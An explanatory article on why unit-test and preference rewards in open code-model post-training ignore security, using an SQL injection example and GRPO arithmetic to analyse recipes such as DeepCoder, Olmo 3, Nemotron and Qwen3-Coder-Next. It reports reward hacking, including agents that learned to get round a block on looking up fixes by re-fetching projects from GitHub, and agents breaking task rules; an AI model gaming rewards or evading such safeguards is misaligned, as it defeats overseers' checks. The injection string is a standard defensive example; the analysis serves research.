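# Unit-test rewards and code security in open post-training of code models

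## How code rewards work and why a vulnerable program can earn full reward

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Its developers first train it to predict text and source code, then put it through *post-training*, a shorter phase meant to make its programs useful. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, an automatic procedure gives each one a score (the *reward*), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring programs more likely. In open pipelines, whose developers publish their methods and often the data and model, the reward usually comes either from running the program on test cases or from *preference pairs*, in which people (or models standing in for them) have marked one of two answers to the same prompt as better.

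Neither source has to involve security. A program can return the right answer on every test and still let an attacker read the whole database. The mechanics of test-based training explain why such a program loses no reward, and when training might even favour it.

### Reinforcement learning from tests

Training starts from a *task*: a description of the wanted program, together with *unit tests*, small checks that run the program on a given input and compare the result with the expected one. The model in training is the *policy*, because for any task it amounts to a probability distribution over the programs it may write. One training step goes like this:

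1. The policy writes several programs for the same task. Each one is a *rollout*. (For a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands over many turns, the rollout is the whole session.)
2. A sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage, runs every rollout on the tests.
3. A scoring rule turns the test results into a number.
4. The algorithm changes the model's weights so that rollouts above the average for their task become more probable, and those below it less.

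Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, drew 16 rollouts for each of 64 tasks per step and ran 768 steps. They compared the two common scoring rules. Suppose a task x has K tests, and let sₖ(y) be 1 if program y passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is

r(x, y) = (s₁(y) + s₂(y) + … + s_K(y)) / K

The *pass-rate reward* is r(x, y). The *all-or-nothing reward* is 1 if r(x, y) = 1 and 0 otherwise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, describe the all-or-nothing form as the mainstream choice. On a hard task, however, every rollout may score 0, leaving nothing to learn from. The pass-rate reward can still give partial credit on such tasks, but this seems to help little. When Li and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-4B with each reward, it solved 46.4% of held-back problems at the first attempt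 after all-or-nothing training and 44.2% after pass-rate training.

Both rules base the reward on the test results alone, which matters more for security than the choice between them. If two programs get the same results on the same tests, they get the same reward, whatever else they do.

Step 4 most often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. For a group of M rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_M, the *advantage* of rollout i is

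Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out the standard deviation with division by M, the convention in the arithmetic below; dividing by M − 1 changes the sizes a little and the signs not at all. The algorithm applies the advantage to every token (word fragment) of the rollout. A positive value makes that text more likely next time, a negative one less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

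GRPO as first published also includes a *KL penalty*, a term that lowers the training objective as the model drifts from a reference copy. Many implementations drop it, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

### A database lookup, written twice

Suppose the task is a Python function that looks up a stock by its symbol. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and one way to write the function is to paste the symbol into the text of the query (*string concatenation*):

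```python
def find_stock(cur, symbol):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = '" + symbol + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

The alternative leaves a placeholder in the query and hands the symbol over separately, as a *bound parameter*:

```python
def find_stock(cur, symbol):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = ?", (symbol,))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

An ordinary test suite fills a table with a few stocks, then checks that looking up IBM returns one row and looking up a missing symbol returns none. Both functions pass and earn full reward.

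Now someone enters `' OR TRUE; --` as the symbol. The input comes from the Python documentation's *sqlite3* page, which warns programmers off the pasted form. The quotation mark ends the string early, `OR TRUE` makes the condition hold for every row, and the two hyphens turn whatever follows into a comment. The first function sends the database this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = '' OR TRUE; --'
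```

and gets back the entire table. The second function searches for a stock with the odd name `' OR TRUE; --` and finds none.

The harm is slight with stock symbols. In the example on MITRE's *CWE-89* page, the query should show users only their own items, but a similar input shows them everyone's. On database servers that accept several statements at once, another input deletes every row in the table.

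A defect that an attacker can exploit in this way is a *vulnerability*, and the type of mistake behind it is a *weakness*. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a numbered list of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). SQL injection, the mistake in the first function, is CWE-89.

There are two ways to check for such mistakes automatically. One is to use a *static analyzer*, which examines source code without running it. On the first function, it would trace `symbol` from the argument to the `execute` call and report that outside input ends up in the query text. Examples include GitHub's CodeQL and Bandit, which is for Python. These tools need no tests, so they are easy to add to a training run, but their rules match particular ways of writing code. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a CodeQL rule for unsafe checks on web addresses that catches two faulty programs,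 misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a safe one. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on programs written by GitHub's assistant Copilot, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the programs and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

A *security test* runs the program on attack input and fails if the attack succeeds. A test for the lookup would use `' OR TRUE; --` as input and fail if any row came back. Peng and colleagues wrote such tests for 119 tasks. The tests check return values, running time (for inputs meant to hang the program), invalid memory access in C, and whether stored data survive an attempted injection. Every task also has a reference program that passes all the functional tests but fails a security test, as the first function does. Someone has to write each security test, and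 it covers only the attack its author had in mind.

Ordinary tests sometimes catch an injection flaw by luck. The pasted query works only if the input contains no single quotation mark. Stock symbols contain none, so the tests for this task miss the flaw. If the task had been a lookup by surname, with O'Reilly among the test cases, the first function would have crashed and lost its reward.

### The arithmetic of four rollouts

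In a group of four rollouts for the lookup task, programs A and B might build the query by concatenation and work. Program C binds its parameter and also works. Program D concatenates too, but it fails because it misspells the column name.

When only tests determine the reward, the four programs receive 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing program gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and the failing one gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the two injectable programs as strongly as the safe one.

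Suppose we add a security score, which is 1 for a secure program and 0 for an insecure one, and make the reward the average of the two scores. The rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.354.

| Program | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward, averaged with security | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insecure, passes | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: insecure, passes | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
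| C: secure, passes | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.41 |
| D: insecure, fails | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.41 |

Training now directly raises the probability of only C, the secure working program. It doesn't directly change the probability of the insecure working programs, but they become less likely as C becomes more likely.

However, averaging can score a useless program as highly as a useful but insecure one. If D were a function that ignored the database and always returned an empty list, no attack on it could succeed. It would score 1 for security, 0 for the tests and 0.5 overall, the same as a working program with an injection flaw. All three programs scoring 0.5 would then get an advantage of −0.58, against +1.73 for C. The rule doesn't determine whether a struggling policy will fall back on empty programs or insecure ones.

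Another option is to add a security test to the ordinary suite, and then the scoring rule starts to matter. Suppose the suite has 19 functional tests and one security test, and D fails all of them. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the original four programs score 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the advantages of A and B fall to −0.58 and that of C rises to +1.73. Under the pass-rate rule, they score 0.95, 0.95, 1 and 0, and the advantages of A, B and C are +0.54, +0.54 and +0.66. The insecure programs still get most of the reinforcement because the security test accounts for only a twentieth of the reward. Wang and colleagues analyse the same imbalance for hard functional tests. In TACO, a collection of programming problems, they found that for 53% of problems more than 90% of the tests were easy for the model Qwen3-8B before training, and that the many easy tests outweigh the few informative ones.

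### Indifference and pressure

The first two columns of numbers show that training on tests does nothing to discourage insecure code. They don't establish the stronger claim that such training makes models write insecure code.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, call this property *indifference*. They prove that any policy that puts all its probability on accepted answers has reached the maximum of the objective, however it divides that probability among them. A policy that always concatenates is, by this measure, exactly as good as one that always binds. With a KL penalty the result is more definite. The best policy π\* is then the starting policy π₀ reweighted by the reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

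π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. Training multiplies the probabilities of two programs with equal reward by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A model that wrote three working concatenated queries for every working one with bound parameters before training would still write them in that ratio afterwards.

In practice, training can depart from its optimum because the algorithm learns only from the programs it samples, and it samples common programs more often than rare ones. Lochab and colleagues show that, among equally rewarded answers, the more probable one therefore tends to gain probability over the others with each update. In a toy model with three correct answers, GRPO put nearly all the probability on the answer that was most likely at the start. When all three started out equally likely, it settled on one arbitrarily. Rare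 answers can disappear altogether. If the policy binds parameters in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains such a program only about 15% of the time. Lochab and colleagues' experiments had no KL penalty and used toy outputs and mathematics, so applying their result to secure and insecure code is an inference. If it holds, training on tests would strengthen whichever habit the model already had, secure or insecure.

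*Pressure*, by contrast, requires a difference in average reward between secure and insecure attempts. Suppose the policy makes both equally often, and 60% of the secure attempts pass the tests against 80% of the insecure ones. The mean all-or-nothing reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation in a large group is about 0.46, so insecure attempts have an average advantage of +0.22 and secure attempts one of −0.22. A secure program that passes gets the same advantage as an insecure program that passes, but fewer secure programs pass. On balance, training therefore moves the policy towards insecure code, even though the reward doesn't measure security.

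*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this situation in general, as a contest between a good and a bad class of answers under an unreliable reward. Without a KL penalty, the bad class dies out or takes over depending on the sign of a single quantity, which measures how well the reward matches true quality. If "bad" means insecure, the bad class takes over in the case of 60 against 80. With a KL penalty, the two classes settle into a balance short of a full takeover. Insecure answers may still dominate that balance, because Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that nearly all the probability ends up on the highest-reward strategy once its reward lead over the next is large enough relative to the penalty.

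The share of insecure attempts after training depends on why the secure attempts fail. Suppose β = 0.1 in the formula above and the policy starts with equal shares of secure and insecure attempts. If the policy can learn which secure programs work, training removes the broken programs of both kinds, and the ratio of insecure to secure settles at 80 to 60, or 57% insecure. If it cannot, and every secure attempt keeps its 60% chance of passing, the formula applies to each kind as a whole. The ratio becomes exp(0.2 / 0.1), about 7.4 to 1, and 88% of attempts are insecure.

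Training can fix some failures. In the second function above, the comma in `(symbol,)` looks like a typing error, but without it Python treats a three-letter symbol as three separate parameters. The count no longer matches the single placeholder, and the call fails. Secure code often has a few more details like this to get wrong. A policy can learn to include the comma, and the pressure this failure creates against secure code then fades.

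Other failures occur because a defence conflicts with the tests. MITRE recommends strict lists of acceptable input as one safeguard against injection. A version of the lookup that accepts only letters and digits would fail a test that asks for BRK.B, the symbol of a Berkshire Hathaway share, because it rejects the full stop. The vulnerable concatenated query would pass. A bound parameter would also pass and is safe, so the test penalises one defence rather than security in general. A harder case is a function that downloads a page from an address the user supplies. A common defence refuses addresses inside the local network, which an attacker could otherwise reach through the server. But unit tests for downloads often run against a small server on the same machine, and any program that refuses local addresses will fail those tests.

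Unit tests can also push training away from vulnerable code, as in the O'Reilly example or when a C program that writes past the end of its memory crashes on an ordinary test. The numbers 60 and 80 are invented. The direction and size of the real effect depend on the tasks and their tests, and experiments with REAL, which combines unit tests with a static analyzer, provide some measurements.

### Func-sec@1, reward hacking and overoptimization

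To see how training has affected security, evaluators need a measure that counts function and security together. The usual measure, from Peng and colleagues, is *func-sec@1*, the share of tasks whose first sampled program passes both the functional and the security tests. Evaluators typically sample n programs per task, count the c programs that pass both sets of tests, and average c/n over the tasks. The more general func-sec@k is the chance that at least one of k programs passes both sets. Its standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *MACGen* (2026) calls the same joint measure F&S@1, and *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls it secure-pass@k.

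Three of the four programs in the group work, so the functional score is 0.75. One both works and is secure, so func-sec@1 is 0.25. Santos de Moura and colleagues study this difference as the functionality-security gap. A security score alone would be a poor substitute, since the function that always returns an empty list would get a perfect score.

*Reward hacking* means increasing the reward without serving its intended purpose. A standard example is a program that stores the expected test outputs and prints them. Li and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the task was to fill each cell of a grid with the product of all the other cells. One rollout multiplied all the cells into a single enormous number and then divided by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it scored higher than a program that was closer to a correct solution but passed fewer tests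 because of a logic error.

By this definition, the concatenated lookup is not a hack, because it does what the task asked. The fault is that the reward leaves out security. Hacking becomes the main worry once the reward includes a security signal. If a policy is rewarded when a static analyzer reports no warnings, it can raise its reward equally by learning to write safe queries or by learning slightly different vulnerable forms that the analyzer's rule misses.

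Telling them apart requires a *held-out measure*, a score from tests or checks that the training reward never uses. Early in a run, the reward and the held-out measure usually rise together. *Overoptimization* is the later stage, when the reward keeps rising but the held-out measure stalls or falls. It is only visible if the two checks differ in kind. If CodeQL both supplies the reward and grades the final model, a policy that has learned to evade its rules will look like one that has learned to write secure code.

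## What open reinforcement-learning recipes for code reward

Developers choose the tasks and tests that determine whether a program like the concatenated lookup keeps its full reward. Most of them rely on tests to assign rewards. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning with verifiable outcomes the dominant recipe for turning a language model into a coding agent.

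Of seven recipes published between April 2025 and November 2026, six reward code for passing tests or resembling a human programmer's patch, with no security term in the reward. The seventh, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, includes secure-coding tasks in one of its stages. The tasks in the other six vary considerably in how much opportunity they give a model to introduce a vulnerability.

### Contest problems

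The research group Agentica and the company Together AI released DeepCoder-14B-Preview in April 2025, after training an existing 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 24,000 programming problems. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* lists 16,000 problems from SYNTHETIC-1, 7,500 from a verified part of TACO, and 600 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems.

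Luo, Tan and colleagues, who led the project, found some popular collections of coding problems too easy for the model. Others had missing or faulty tests, which produced misleading rewards and destabilized training. The team therefore kept only problems that had at least five tests and whose official solution passed them all.

DeepCoder's reward is all-or-nothing, but it uses only a subset of the tests when a problem has many. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a program had to pass a problem's 15 most challenging tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says the reward is strict to guard against reward hacking.

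If anyone added security tests to such a suite, the shortcut of preferring long inputs would drop the 13-character attack string in the lookup example and keep long, harmless inputs.

Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* uses the same 24,000 problems but starts from Qwen3-14B. Each problem has hundreds of tests on average. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and −1 if, on any test, it gives a wrong answer, runs for more than 15 seconds or needs more than 4 GB of memory. Using −1 instead of 0 doesn't change GRPO's normalized advantages.

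Both projects improved their models' coding scores, as they intended. DeepCoder solved 60.6% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt, compared with 53.0% for its starting model, according to Agentica's model card. NousCoder improved from 60.79% to 67.87% on a later set. Neither team reports a security score.

A security score would detect little on the training problems themselves. A contest problem might be to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The program reads the list and prints one number. It has no database to query, no other user's records to protect and no secret to encrypt, so injection, missing access checks and weak cryptography have almost nowhere to occur.

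Contest programs do have a few places where security flaws can occur. A Python program can read the line `[3, 1, 2]` with `eval`, which executes whatever text it receives. That passes every test, but on a public website it would let a visitor run code on the server. A contest program in C can also write past the end of an array.

Time and memory limits are the closest these rewards come to a security check. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates test rewards with a short function for the nth Fibonacci number, which earns a reward of 1 for correct answers at n = 0, 1 and 10. The function calls itself twice at each step, so n = 100 takes about 10²¹ calls. Anyone who could send that number to a server running the function would tie up the server. A contest suite with a large input and a time limit would catch this problem, which the book's three tests miss.

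Contest problems also guarantee well-formed input. If the problem statement says that a list has at most 100,000 entries, every test stays within that limit, and a program that checks it earns no extra reward. A model might learn from thousands of such problems to trust its input, and do the same in web code. This is a guess, and testing it would require running a security benchmark before and after training. It is clearer that the choice between a concatenated query and a bound parameter rarely comes up in contest problems, so training on them gives the model few chances to learn either.

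### Tests that models write

The Allen Institute for AI used a wider range of material for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolci-Think-RL, a dataset of 104,869 prompts for training the family's reasoning models. Of the prompts, 23,110 are coding problems, and the rest cover mathematics, instruction following and general chat. The largest coding source, AceCoder, supplies 9,767 problems that ask for a function. The other coding sources use the contest format, in which a program reads input and prints output.

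The Olmo developers tried both of the usual scoring rules, the share of tests passed and all-or-nothing. Their account of the reward describes no security term for code. (The letters CWE do appear in the report, but there they stand for "common word extraction", an exercise in counting words in long documents.)

About half of the coding set came from AceCoder and an NVIDIA collection. For these problems, the developers used a pipeline that rewrote each problem and generated a solution and tests. If the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, they kept the problem and deleted the tests that the solution failed.

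This is a sensible way to remove wrong tests, but it treats the generated solution as correct. Suppose a problem asks for a lookup by surname, the generated solution builds its SQL query by concatenating strings, and one of ten tests uses the name O'Reilly. The solution passes nine tests but crashes on O'Reilly because of the apostrophe. The filter deletes that test, and a solution that concatenates its query then earns full reward. Such filtering can therefore remove tests that would have caught a vulnerability by chance.

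### Repository tasks

A model has much more opportunity to introduce vulnerabilities in *repository tasks*, where it must fix a bug or add a feature in an existing software project. Many such projects have logins, databases and file uploads. The project's own tests usually determine the reward. Some fail before the change and must pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing.

Suppose the request is to add a search box to a shop's page of past orders. The tests check that a search for "lamp" finds two orders and that the rest of the page still works. A patch that pastes the search term into an SQL query passes. So does a patch that forgets to restrict the search to the customer's own orders, unless a test happens to set up a second customer. The reward pays for security only where the project's developers wrote a test for it, as they may have done if the original bug was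 itself a vulnerability. (Project tests can also be plain wrong, a problem that comes up again with SecureVibe.)

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's open model of the same name, which has 120 billion parameters. The first stage mixes 21 training environments, including contest problems and single-step patches. The second is devoted to GitHub issues. Each rollout starts a container with a copy of the project, and the model works on an issue through OpenHands, a program that lets it edit files and run commands, until it has a patch. The reward is 1 if the patch passes the project's tests and 0 if it fails. The third stage uses a reward model for human preference.

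Two of the 21 environments concern safety. One discourages needless refusals, and the other trains resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Both deal with what the model agrees to do, and the report describes no reward term for the security of the code the model writes. NVIDIA protected its own machines from the agents with a filter that blocks commands such as `killall`, which could have stopped training processes on the same computer.

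For some programming tasks, NVIDIA also used PivotRL, a method that needs less compute. It picks out steps in expert models' recorded sessions where the choice of action by the model in training is uncertain, and rewards actions similar to the recorded one. This reward can promote secure coding only through examples in the recordings.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA recipe, gives up running the code altogether in its software-engineering stage, because executing every patch in a container is hard to scale. It compares the model's patch p with the patch p\* that a human programmer wrote:

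- r = 1 if the two match in wording
- r = 0 if p leaves the original code unchanged
- r = −1 if p is not valid code
- r = s(p, p\*) otherwise

For the score s, a language model compares the two patches, and the probability it gives to the answer "YES" becomes the reward.

No part of this formula measures security, but comparison with the human patch can reward it indirectly. If the programmer used bound parameters, a judge that detects the difference should give a concatenated query a lower score, which ordinary tests would not do. A judge that misses the difference will treat the two queries as equivalent, since they return the same rows for ordinary input. If the programmer's own patch is vulnerable, an exact copy receives the maximum reward, while a safer version may receive less.

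The most recent recipe returns to strict tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026) reports training runs by the data company Surge AI on NVIDIA's newer model. For the software-engineering run, experts wrote requests for features, bug fixes and changes of behaviour in real open-source projects. A rollout earns the reward only if every hidden test passes in a fresh sandbox. The run raised the model's score from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of repository tasks, but left its score on the related SWE-bench Verified about the same (73.3% before, 72.8% after). None of the benchmarks for this run measures security.

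Hidden tests make it harder to write code that fits only the visible checks, but they don't change what the reward covers. A test that searches for "lamp" doesn't detect an injection vulnerability, whether the test is hidden or visible.

DeepCoder, NousCoder, Olmo 3, Nemotron-Cascade's software-engineering stage and the Surge AI runs also leave out the KL penalty. The penalty would tend to preserve the ratio of secure to insecure programs that earn the same reward. Agentica dropped it to let the model move freely away from its starting point and to avoid the extra computation of running a reference copy, and the Olmo developers found that removing it neither destabilized training nor led to overoptimization. The omission can hardly affect security on contest problems. On repository tasks, a secure and an insecure patch often both pass, and the result of Lochab and colleagues suggests that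 without the penalty the model would produce even more of whichever kind it already writes more often.

### Security tasks in Qwen3-Coder-Next

Qwen3-Coder-Next is an 80-billion-parameter model for coding agents. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) mentions security at two points in the model's training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. For this stage, the Qwen team filtered candidate answers to coding questions for functional correctness and security.

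The second stage is reinforcement learning on single-turn tasks, where the model answers once without using tools. The Qwen team criticizes earlier work for training almost exclusively on contest problems, and adds tasks that involve libraries, data formats and several programming languages. Some tasks ask the model to write secure code in situations prone to vulnerabilities, or to repair vulnerable code. The reward comes from running tests, so this stage does reward security.

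How well the reward accounts for security depends on the tests, but the Qwen report says only that function and security are "properly covered". The team used models to generate several candidate tests for each task and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. This works when most solutions are right, but on an attack input, most may share the same flaw. If seven of ten database lookups concatenate user input into the SQL query, the majority output for `' OR TRUE; --` is the entire table, and a test expecting that output would penalize the three safe programs. A simple majority vote would not prevent this, though the Qwen team may have handled security tests differently.

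The software-engineering stage has no comparable term. Its reward depends on completing the task, with penalties for overlong sessions and malformed tool calls. To supplement real GitHub changes, the team planted bugs in working projects and kept only those that made an existing test fail. This ensures that every task has a checkable solution, but it also excludes planted vulnerabilities that don't cause a test to fail. A bug that replaces a bound SQL parameter with string concatenation, for example, would usually be excluded because every test would still pass.

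The same stage shows that a model trained on a test reward can learn to get around safeguards against cheating. The team had removed the later history of each project so that agents couldn't look up the real fix there. As training went on, agents learned to retrieve the fix by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading it again. The team then blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a network tool such as `git` or `curl`, and found no more such cases when it inspected sessions by hand.

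The developers trained separate expert models for the single-turn and software-engineering stages and two other areas, then distilled them into one by training it to reproduce what the experts do. Two of the benchmarks they tested it on measure secure coding. One is CWEval, the set of 119 tasks from Peng and colleagues. The other, SecCodeBench, has 53 Java tasks, most of them based on past vulnerabilities at Alibaba. It weights its scores by severity and includes versions with and without a hint to write secure code.

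| Model | CWEval: func@1 | CWEval: func-sec@1 | SecCodeBench: writing code, no hint | SecCodeBench: writing code, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.27 | 74.75 | 52.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.55 | 71.72 | 43.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80.17 | 56.32 | 61.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.53 | 54.71 | 43.1 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.44 | 46.39 | 29.4 | 56.0 |

On CWEval, 80.17% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's programs work, and 56.32% both work and pass the security tests. So about 70% of its working programs pass the security tests, compared with about 65% for the two other open models and 81% for Claude Opus 4.5.

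The scores don't show whether the security tasks produced that lead or the model's first place on SecCodeBench without a hint. The team compares finished models that differ in almost everything, and gives no result for the same model trained without the security tasks. SecCodeBench is also Alibaba's own benchmark, so the training tasks may resemble it more closely than they resemble CWEval, where the model falls well behind both Claude models.

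### Why developers leave security out

A reward based on unit tests needs no learned reward model, as the RLHF Book points out, and the same program gets the same score every time unless it runs close to a time limit. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends basing rewards for code generation on execution wherever tests exist, and using preference rewards only for secondary goals. The survey treats code security as a separate task from code generation, as do most of the recipes.

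Good functional tests are scarce. Luo and colleagues blame the shortage for reinforcement learning's slower progress in code than in mathematics, and Nous Research estimates that the 24,000 problems are already a significant share of all contest problems available in a standard format. Security tests are far rarer. CWEval has about one task for every 200 in DeepCoder's training set. A static analyzer needs no tests, but if it finds only a quarter of the flaws, as CodeQL did on Copilot's programs, it will pass many vulnerable programs as secure. Developers who discarded problems with faulty tests have reason to be wary of such an unreliable signal.

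Security is irrelevant for a model meant for contests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists its model's results on each problem in 40 rounds on the contest site Codeforces, and no round awards points for resisting an attack.

The argument is weaker for models that work on real projects, where the case for a test-only reward depends on security being handled somewhere else. One option is to handle it in the prompt. In the Qwen team's results, the security hint in SecCodeBench raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 20.7 points and GLM-4.7's by 26.6, but DeepSeek-V3.2's by only 7.1. However, users have to include such a hint, and those who don't know about injection are unlikely to ask for protection against it.

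People or models could also review the code for vulnerabilities the reward missed. The Qwen team gave the same five models pairs of nearly identical functions, one vulnerable and one harmless, from the PrimeVul benchmark. Random guessing would get both functions right in 25% of pairs. GLM-4.7 did so in 20.55%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 9.02% and Qwen3-Coder-Next in 0.88%. (Higher is better, since these are the shares of pairs judged correctly, although the Qwen team presents the last figure as a strength.) The models saw each function without the rest of its program, and newer models may well do better. Still, these results are little evidence that a model of that generation could catch what the reward had missed.

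A model can also learn to write secure code in a different training stage, such as Qwen's filtered fine-tuning, but later training can undo what it learned. NVIDIA found that training Nemotron 3 Super on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, whereas training on all 21 together gave stable gains. That is a good reason to mix many kinds of task, but it also suggests that the model could lose skills that no environment trains. NVIDIA's evaluation of the finished model has no security benchmark, so it would not have detected a loss of secure coding habits.

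Mehta and Chen report a related side result, though it concerns office work rather than code. They tested two of their models on AutomationBench, where an agent carries out business tasks that come with rules. One had trained on tool use, with a reward that fell to zero or below if the agent changed something it was told to leave alone. The other had trained on answering questions about documents, with no such penalty. Both completed more tasks than the original model. The share of tasks with at least one broken rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5% for the model trained with the penalty, and rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for the other. The two runs also differed in their tasks and tools, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Still, the second model completed more tasks while breaking rules on a larger share of them, which its pass rate alone would not have shown.

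### The recipes side by side

| Recipe | Coding tasks | Reward | Security term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder (Agentica) | About 24,000 contest problems | Paid only if all tests pass in time; the 15 hardest where there are many | None |
| NousCoder-14B (Nous Research) | The same problems | 1 if all tests pass, −1 otherwise | None |
| *Olmo 3*, Dolci-Think-RL | 23,110 problems, in contest or function format | Tests; developers tried both the share passed and all-or-nothing | None |
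| *Nemotron-Cascade*, software-engineering stage | Code repairs with a known human patch | Similarity to the human patch; −1 for invalid code | None, except through the human patch |
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, software-engineering stage | GitHub issues | 1 or 0 from the project's tests | None, unless a project's tests include one |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (Mehta and Chen) | Expert-written requests in real projects | Paid only if every hidden test passes | None, unless a hidden test includes one |
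| Qwen3-Coder-Next, single-turn stage | Varied coding tasks, including secure coding and repair | Tests written by models | Yes, on the security tasks |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, software-engineering stage | GitHub changes and planted bugs | Task completion, with penalties for overlong sessions and malformed tool calls | None, unless a project's tests include one |

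## Preference data and user approval as rewards for code

A person who reads a program might notice a flaw that no test covers, so preference data could reward secure code where unit tests don't. Several open recipes base part of their reward on preference data, but this helps security only if raters look for vulnerabilities and recognize them.

### From pairs to rewards

Let y⁺ be the preferred answer to a prompt x, and y⁻ the rejected one. The traditional way to use preference pairs is to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

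P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score new rollouts, and GRPO uses these scores the same way it uses test results.

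The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) does this with a publicly available reward model. Its developers excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts from this stage because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints. A reward model with that limitation seems unlikely to catch a subtle vulnerability.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) needs no reward model. It trains the policy π on the pairs themselves, using a frozen copy π₀ for reference, to minimize

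L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

With either method, security affects training only if it changes which answer wins. A rater who runs both versions of the stock lookup on IBM gets the same row from both. To prefer the bound parameter for its safety, the rater has to recognize that concatenation is dangerous or think to try an attack string. Otherwise, the rater will choose based on the comments or the explanation. If the concatenated version has the clearer explanation, it becomes y⁺, and training makes the model more likely to produce the injection flaw, whereas unit tests would have given both versions equal reward.

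### What raters and judge models score

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is among the main open preference datasets that include code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe 40,476 pairs, of which 8,857 concern code in 14 languages. Raters of code needed work experience in software engineering. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five axes:

- correctness and completeness
- coherence and clarity
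- simple or complex language
- brevity or wordiness
- overall helpfulness

For code, raters also considered whether the program had enough comments and followed established coding styles. The guidelines don't tell them to look for security flaws, but the helpfulness score covers any other relevant quality, so a rater who noticed an injection flaw could mark the answer down.

If two answers seem tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. This rule happens to favour the safe stock lookup, which is four characters shorter than the vulnerable one, but defences more often add code. For example, a function that checks whether the user may see a record is longer than one that skips the check, so the rule would lead a rater who misses the security difference to choose the vulnerable function.

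The way NVIDIA combined the ratings could also hide a vulnerability that only one rater noticed. Three to five people judged each pair, and NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most. Suppose four raters slightly prefer a neat program that is vulnerable to injection, while the fifth spots the flaw and rates the other program much better. NVIDIA would then discard the fifth judgment as an outlier and record the vulnerable program as the preferred answer.

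Public arenas, where users compare answers from two models, supply another large share of open preference data. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that users in Chatbot Arena choose the answer they would use. Each user therefore decides whether security matters.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA turned both kinds of data into a reward by training a large language model as a judge on HelpSteer3, arena votes and synthetic safety examples. The judge reads two answers to the same prompt and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

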